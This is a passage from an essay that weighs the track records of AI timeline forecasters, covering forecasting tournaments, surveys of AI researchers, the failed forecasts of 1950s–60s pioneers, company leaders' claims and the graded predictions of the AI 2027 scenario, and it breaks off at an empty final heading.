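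Some of the gap may also reflect when forecasters learned of new results. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first-stage 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55% because, unlike the experts, they hadn't taken Minerva's 50% into account. Google published Minerva close to the deadline, and he thought the experts may have heard about it in time while some superforecasters may have run out of time. Still, a forecaster who sees a record of 7% and gives AI only a 5% chance of passing 55% within two years is very confident that nothing unusual will happen.

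Over all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

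Many of the questions favored rules like these, since some were about unlikely events that then didn't happen and others were about quantities that move slowly. A forecaster who always expected no change would have done well on those and terribly on the four AI questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. That was weak evidence that the group could beat the no-change rule, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

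Participants instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' forecast was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

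The experts therefore expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may have been more inclined to expect change in general, or experts may tend to overrate the prospects of technologies they know well. Either tendency could produce this pattern even if the experts had no special insight into AI, so it's hard to know how much credit to give them for doing better on the AI questions.

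Comparing the two camps with the XPT is also hard, because both of its groups had median AGI dates after 2050. The results show that people with late dates made AI forecasts in 2022 that were too slow, but they don't show how people with early dates would have done on the same questions. The institute found no consistent link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

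In 2016, Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. The 352 who responded forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. When she repeated the survey with the same wording in 2022, 740 researchers took part, most of them for the first time. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded both surveys with the help of judges, but warned that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective.

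| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved, as graded in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
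| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

Researchers forecast well in 2016. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. That was Angry Birds, where AI had not beaten people by the end of the interval. Researchers' 2022 forecasts were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached, and eight of the nine arrived before the 90% intervals began.

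AI had already achieved some of those nine milestones when the survey went out, so researchers may have assumed they were misreading the question. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five milestones that no AI had met before. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

Alexander doubts that AI researchers got much worse at forecasting in six years. He suspects that many people answer by choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable, perhaps three for an easy milestone and five to ten for a harder one. If everyone did that, the predicted date for each milestone would be six years later in the second survey, whereas it would stay the same if they were predicting actual dates and had learned nothing new. The median milestone moved three years later. On this view, the researchers surveyed in 2016 may have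 looked so accurate partly because AI happened to speed up at the right time.

Researchers' answers about AGI also changed a lot with the wording. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for machines that could do the same for every occupation.

By either answer, the 2016 researchers belonged to the long-timeline camp, but their forecasts of nearer milestones showed no bias. The 2022 researchers still had a median AGI date in the 2050s, and their forecasts were too slow every time. A late AGI date therefore doesn't imply that someone's forecasts for the next few years will be too slow, although that would have been a good guess in 2022.

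Critics of long timelines sometimes also point out that AGI forecasts keep moving earlier. According to Alexander, the crowd forecast on a Metaculus question about a fairly undemanding version of general AI began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. Cotra moved her median from 2052 to 2040 in two years. These revisions make the older dates look too late, but no one can score those dates until AGI arrives or the dates pass. A revision may also be a mistake, since the Metaculus forecast moved about 15 years later, for no obvious reason, before it fell again.

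AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2023, publishing the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and once more in December 2024. By the time it published the December 2024 results in 2026, one of the forecasts looked far too slow. According to Todd, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. The example in the question was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics foundation offers $1 million each. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics.

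If that solution holds up, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late, on a question they had answered less than two years before. The median doesn't show how unlikely they thought an early solution was, since someone with a median of 2054 could still give it a 5% or 10% chance by 2027. But the earlier surveys were also far off. Proving a theorem fit for a top journal is easier than solving a Millennium problem, and the 2022 researchers had already moved their date for that from 2066 to 2037. They would have needed to move it another eleven years, to 2026.

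These surveys may have done worst on mathematics, but other people also underestimated progress there, including some who expected AGI soon. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

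### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's participants are a better test of the long-timeline camp than most forecasters, because the institute has asked them directly when they expect AGI and they typically answer around 2050.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

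A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test behind these percentages had only 15 problems at the time, and that the leading models had each solved one. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The commenter also noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so the field as a whole had moved less than the best single score suggests. The forecast was still much too low, but a difference of a few problems made the miss look very large.

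Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. The table gives the panel's usual answer, Todd's answer, and the outcome.

| Question | Usual forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
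| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Interval included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (frontier AI companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

The FrontierMath miss is the most informative. Todd had not expected AI to reach 97% until 2030, but it did so more than three years earlier, and he had been more bullish than most of the panel. The AI Digest's respondents answered months earlier, with less information, yet their median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, according to Epoch AI. They were much more focused on AI than the panel and expected AGI much sooner. Neither survey was designed to make this comparison, and one benchmark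 can't settle much, but the result should trouble defenders of long timelines.

Revenue also beat forecasts from people with short timelines. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Of Todd's own forecasts, only the one for revenue may turn out to be too high.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell if it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something in between. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees the first as trivial and expects another two points next time, when the score should double. The same mistake probably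 explains some of the other misses, since MATH, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all started with single-digit scores. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected for both mistakes and his forecasts had improved.

He scored his own forecasts, and he isn't a neutral judge of AI progress, having published a well-known case for AGI by 2030. He also didn't use a proper scoring rule, but counted how many outcomes fell within his intervals. He found that three did and that his other two forecasts were far too slow. His review is therefore good evidence of the direction of the errors, but much weaker evidence of who was better. Still, he had little reason to exaggerate his own mistakes, and the institute had reached a similar view of the programming benchmark months before.

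The panel forecast other outcomes more accurately than benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. People with long timelines often care more about these effects than about benchmark scores.

These comparisons are between experts, superforecasters and the public. To compare the camps, someone would have to score the panelists who expect AGI early separately from those who expect it late. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics, which would come close to such a comparison.

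### Whether the forecasters knew enough about AI

Defenders of long timelines can reply that many of these forecasters, especially in the XPT, didn't know much about AI. If so, their forecasts are evidence about uninformed forecasters and don't count against well-informed people with long timelines.

Participants' own accounts give this some support. One superforecaster recalled noticing nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and said many of his fellows saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to past disappointments. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant said he spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with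 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical either.

Ezra Karger, who helped design the XPT, has answered a related criticism, that participants didn't engage seriously with each other's arguments. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that the institute later brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very skeptical of the danger, and that each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought that they largely understood each other by the end, but they had hardly converged. That suggests the XPT's disagreements about AI risk weren't due only to haste. The follow-up didn't test the benchmark forecasts, so it doesn't explain or excuse how poor they were.

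A better test of the objection is whether people who knew more about AI made smaller mistakes. In the XPT they did, since the experts gave the AI results more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters did. But the researchers in Grace's 2022 survey, who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences, were wrong on nearly every milestone. They were answering a long questionnaire with no stake in being accurate, which is the difference Steinhardt noticed between experts' casual remarks and their formal forecasts. LEAP's experts made formal forecasts three years later, after seeing how fast AI could progress, and still expected a programming score in 2030 that AI reached within weeks.

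Good general forecasters also seem to find AI unusually hard. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. On average, the crowd beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across all the questions but by only 0.88 on the AI ones. Alexander notes that Metaculus may ask harder questions about AI, so the gap doesn't prove that the forecasters lacked knowledge.

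The objection is therefore strongest for the XPT's superforecasters and weak for everyone else. Erdil, for example, could fairly ask critics to leave people who mistook GPT-3 for hype out of his camp's record. But the camp would then have to rely on Grace's researchers and LEAP's experts, who knew more but whose forecasts were also too slow, or on individual writers with long timelines, few of whom have published enough numerical forecasts to score.

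## Records of forecasts that were too fast

People who doubt short timelines can point to a much older record. Prominent AI researchers began predicting human-level machines in the 1950s, and most of their dates passed decades ago. Skeptics also cite more recent misses, such as Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the bolder promises of company leaders. But few of these forecasters gave probabilities, and the earliest ones were building a very different kind of AI from today's.

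### Simon, Newell and Minsky

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a talk to operations researchers. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, with whom he had helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the extract in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they predicted that a computer would become the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. They also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", that a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value", and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

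Other pioneers made broader forecasts, and the table puts the main ones together.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra; beyond dispute by 2026 |
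| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics admire a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Never |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Not by then |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Roughly the 1990s | Not by then |

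Simon's chess forecast was for ten years, but the win took forty. In emails the year after Deep Blue's win (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons. Presumably he was giving himself credit for the direction of progress. But he had attached a date to each prediction, and if dates are ignored, forecasts of progress in a technology that keeps improving will almost always come true.

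He and Newell had admitted in the talk that there were still very few successful programs of their kind. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another played decent checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. They had no series of measurements to extrapolate from.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite a 1965 book for it. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He dates this one to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.

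This only partly defends the prediction. Comparative advantage explains why people might keep jobs even if machines could do everything, since it makes sense to leave people the work in which the machines' lead is smallest. But Simon's claim about what machines could do was still false in 1980, whichever reading is right. The context does show that he wasn't forecasting mass unemployment or superintelligence, although people who quote the single sentence tend to assume he was.

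In 1961, aged 33, Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his and his colleagues' lifetime. He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, though he had hedged the forecast with "may". By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". This later forecast is stronger evidence against him, although "a generation" and "few compartments" are both somewhat open to interpretation.

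Minsky probably never said the most dramatic quotation attributed to him. In a *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and he described the robot Shakey hurrying between offices when, according to one of the robot's builders, the team had demonstrated nothing for him. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered in his own favor, but the quotation is too doubtful to score in either case.

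Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, came closest to giving a forecast that someone could score. He guessed 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that the event happened within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. Over the eleven years to 1970, his central date moved about fifteen years later, and all his ranges have now passed.

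### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers did not discuss how soon human-level machines would arrive, so a few famous researchers can make their whole generation look reckless. He suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about timelines.

Some experts doubted the fast forecasts at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Pierce called their examples nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the field in 1965. Muehlhauser expected to dislike it but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, for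 roughly the right reasons.

The earliest known poll also included forecasts that were too fast. In a 1972 survey published in 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

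The largest group therefore had timelines that would now count as very long. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median date was around 2013. So the typical respondent expected AGI in four decades, which was still too early, and the 27% with the shortest timelines made the largest errors. The poll is good evidence that short timelines were wrong in 1972 and that Simon's and Minsky's views weren't typical of the field.

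Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He thinks few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that, partly because they remembered how badly the first forecasts had gone. A second boom in the early 1980s centered on "expert systems", programs that captured a specialist's rules for a narrow task. In 1984, near its height, senior researchers held a panel to warn that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". The claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the 1950s is therefore misleading. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three from individuals were made between 1971 and 1992.

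### The database of AI predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, began that collection by searching the literature for predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used it in *How We're Predicting AI*, the best-known study of the subject. The database held 257 predictions, 95 of which they could treat as forecasts of when AI would arrive. They gave each forecast a single "median AI" date, using the midpoint if the forecaster had offered a range.

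Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about AI forecasts. They found no support for the first, that people predict AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths. The second is that people always predict AI is about 20 years away, and they found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common among both experts and non-experts. They also concluded that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that expert forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like the old forecasts that had already failed.

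The comparison of experts with non-experts is the weakest part and shouldn't carry much weight, because AI Impacts later reported an error in it. The sample is also a problem. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts by individuals from the same collection and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, belonged to the circle of futurists. Searchers from another community might have found quite different forecasts. Muehlhauser also kept finding discrepancies between what forecasters wrote and how later sources reported it.

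Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't count against the short-timeline camp in particular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as a "moving horizon", a tendency to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates are only a few years away, but Erdil's was 20 years away when he gave it, and LEAP's panelists in 2026 gave median dates 21 and 24 years away. A forecaster who distrusts "20 years from now" as a lazy answer therefore has more reason to scrutinize the long-timeline camp. Some in that camp, including Erdil, have careful reasons for their dates, but so, probably, did some forecasters in the database.

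### Hinton and the company leaders

In 2016, Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also consult with other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for difficult cases.

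Sceptics cite Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists more than any other recent miss. It is a fair warning about predicting the end of a profession, but a poor example of the short-timeline camp's forecasting, because Hinton wasn't in that camp. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had until recently thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. If each forecast counts under the view the forecaster held at the time, this one belongs to the long-timeline camp. It suggests that forecasts about jobs can go wrong in much the same way whatever the forecaster believes about AGI.

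Company leaders are a better fit, and they also have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. Todd thought that the leaders, unlike almost everyone else, had mostly expected slightly too much progress. He wrote that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This was his overall impression, and he didn't publish a list of claims to support it. At the upper end of that range, a six-month forecast is off by a factor of three, which is not far from the fourfold error in Simon's chess prediction. If leaders' AGI forecasts were off by the same factor, AGI forecast to be three years away could be nine years away.

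A writer on the forum LessWrong who posts as jessicata does keep a list. She collects dated predictions each year and later grades them. Of those about 2025, most overestimated progress:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Her grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025 | False "in the relevant sense" |
| Elon Musk, in 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
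| Victor Taelin, a programmer | AGI by the end of 2025, defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | False |
| Aidan McLau, an AI researcher | 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | False |
| Gary Marcus | No system completes more than four of a set list of hard tasks in 2025 | Correct |

She warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking things. Failed predictions also get collected because they are entertaining. Some of the grades are also debatable. Amodei didn't say whether he meant 90% of all lines, of the lines a company keeps, or of economically useful code, and commenters argued over each reading. Musk's forecast is easier to grade. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure", and with less than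 a month left it hasn't arrived.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about nine months after McLau's deadline, far closer to his date than to the surveyed researchers' median of 2054. But on a yes-or-no question about 2025, McLau, who gave 60%, scores worse than a researcher who gave 0.1% and expected to wait three decades. Deadlines that have already passed can only reveal forecasts that were too early. A scorer would also have to ask about later years to see which forecast was closer.

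Longer forecasts have a mixed record. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum writer graded the essay's eight major predictions as of mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. That error doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner expected AI to improve too quickly.

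### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has warned for over 20 years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk because Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology was mixed at best.

Garfinkel's clearest examples were old. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considered a third example more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small project to leap suddenly ahead of the world without huge amounts of computing power. Progress has instead come from enormous computing budgets, and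 several companies have stayed close together.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first two forecasts and has since publicly disowned much of what he wrote then. Garfinkel had acknowledged Yudkowsky's age, but thought the episodes still showed a habit of stating dramatic views too confidently. Defenders also objected that Garfinkel's list left out what Yudkowsky got right, such as taking advanced AI seriously when few academics did.

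The second objection has since become stronger. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so the likelihood ratio was at least 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. One result can't outweigh a pattern, and 16% wasn't an impressive forecast. But Yudkowsky committed to a number beforehand, against a named opponent, so his Olympiad forecast is better evidence than a remark someone found later.

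Garfinkel's argument was also mainly about the probability of catastrophe. Someone could accept it entirely and still trust Kokotajlo on dates, because Yudkowsky's early forecasts are evidence about the rest of the camp only if its members relied on his judgment.

### The AI 2027 scenario's grades

The fullest recent record comes from the short-timeline camp itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a month-by-month scenario with enough numbers to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated a pace for each quantity, where 50% means that reality took twice as long as the scenario to make the same progress. Their estimate of the overall pace was about 65%.

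| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind |

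In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the speed-up figure was low mostly because the scenario had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start. Its forecast of later growth was less far off.

Progress in coding time horizons ran at 104% of the pace the model predicted, but only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which was meant to illustrate the model but contained an error. A reader who trusted the graph in April 2025 was misled into expecting faster progress, even though the model's prediction was close.

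The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gives a pace of 75%, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, so that computing power counted only once, which gives between 58% and 66%. Their choice to lead with the less flattering figure is a point in favor of their grading.

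Their qualitative predictions mostly held up, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but fail at ordinary tasks and struggle to gain widespread use. Many of these predictions were easy to make, and they admitted this about one passage, which was already true at publication.

In July 2026, a preliminary update raised the pace to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90% that August. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the items counted. They had dropped some older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where SWE-bench had been one of the worst misses. The largest remaining error in the August update was about public opinion, since the survey they used showed no rise in attention to AI. They also called the scenario's mid-2026 section "more of a miss", because China hadn't merged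 its AI projects into one national effort and leading US companies were probably less secure than the scenario's fictional one.

By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI progress was ahead of the scenario on the measure they care about most. If METR's estimates are right, AI was speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. The same measure had looked far behind schedule nine months earlier, so AI progress changed abruptly, their estimates of it are unreliable, or both.

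Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a company's best engineers at any coding task, was 2030. A scenario built around the most likely year will tend to be too fast when the slower possibilities stretch over decades. The 65% figure therefore overstates how wrong their full forecasts were, though the title encouraged readers to remember only 2027.

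Kokotajlo made earlier forecasts in a 2021 post on what AI would look like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting most of it right. Two of the exceptions happened sooner than he predicted. AI beat human players at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dates.

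### Does the 1960s record belong to today's camp?

The best reason to count the old optimists' failed forecasts against today's short-timeline camp is that the old optimists also had reasons to trust their methods. Simon and Newell believed they had the elements of a theory of how people solve difficult problems. Many of their colleagues thought chess held the essence of intelligence, so a machine that mastered it would be most of the way to mastering everything. Today's short-timeline forecasters give similar weight to coding and AI research. Conversable Economist argues that the most imaginative experts may be so excited by progress that they underestimate the work that remains. On this view, new methods are not a reason to dismiss the old record, because people who expect AGI soon have always had new methods.

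On the opposite view, past accuracy is informative because a forecaster is likely to bring the same judgment or method to the next question, and Lifland and Kokotajlo share neither with Simon. They extrapolate years of measurements, publish probability ranges, and have moved their dates in both directions as results came in. The early forecasts closest to their approach are three made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, which extrapolated computing power to predict when it would match estimates of the brain's.

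The long-timeline camp also can't simply claim credit for the early sceptics. Dreyfus was criticizing programs that followed explicit rules. Shannon suggested in 1961 that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a machine whose functions were spread across many components, none with an easily described job, which is a fair description of a modern neural network. Both men were right to doubt the AI of the 1960s, but their reasons are poor ones for doubting today's.

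The second answer is stronger, mainly because Kokotajlo's own forecasts since 2021 can be scored, and they are better evidence of his accuracy than Simon's record. The old forecasts are also not fully independent of each other. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy all attended AI's founding workshop in 1956 and shared many assumptions, so their misses were largely one mistake. That mistake still deserves some weight when judging a forecast that can't yet be checked. Simon and his colleagues wrongly expected success in one demanding field to carry over soon to the rest, and the AI Futures Project has to defend a similar expectation when it predicts that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive soon after AI able to automate AI research.

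## Choosing questions that do not decide the answer in advance

Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about benchmark scores or mathematics, while most of those that proved too fast were about AGI itself, jobs, or what AI would soon do in the wider world. Someone compiling a track record can therefore come close to showing that forecasters were too slow, or that they were too fast, by choosing which kind of question to include, even if they report every forecast accurately. This can happen without bad faith, since a person who thinks benchmarks are the best measure of progress will naturally collect benchmark forecasts.

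### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which offered prize money for accurate forecasts. The questions had time horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the crowd had expected too much or too little progress.

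For each question, Prieto took the site's combined forecast at closing time and found the percentile at which the true value fell. A result at the 90th percentile means the crowd had given only a 10% chance to a result at least that high. If a crowd is unbiased, the results scatter evenly across the percentiles, and if it expects too little progress, they bunch at the top. Over all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias.

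The questions fell into four categories, however, and the crowd made different mistakes in each.

| Category | Example | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chips | Expected too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too much |
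| Economic indicators | Market value of large technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but within the range of chance |

The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though less clearly for the economic questions. The overall result was neutral because errors in opposite directions averaged out, so it depended on how many questions of each kind the tournament included.

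The mix of questions alone can decide which forecaster the record favors. Suppose a bullish forecaster gives every benchmark result twice the probability that a cautious one does, and the cautious one gives every computing result twice the probability that the bullish one does. With ten questions of each kind, the likelihood ratios cancel exactly. With twelve benchmark questions and eight on computing, the record favors the bullish forecaster by 16 to 1, and with eight and twelve it favors the cautious one by the same amount. Those odds are too strong if the questions are related.

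There are good arguments for dropping some of the questions that made the crowd look too optimistic. One measure of computing power covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of papers in a six-month window may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Prieto raised both points himself, and later blamed the largest misses on computing questions on a jump in chip prices, probably due to pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining.

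A supporter of short timelines could fairly make these objections, but they would be more convincing from someone who had made them before the results came in. Afterwards, people can find a reason to discard almost any question. A supporter of long timelines could just as easily discard benchmark questions because developers train their models to do well on them.

The direction of the error within a category can also change. The tournament's crowd was slightly too optimistic on economic indicators, but the AI Digest's respondents expected barely half the revenue that AI companies reached in 2025. Most of the resolved Metaculus questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the crowd's errors are weak evidence about forecasts made since.

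### Predictions that people remember

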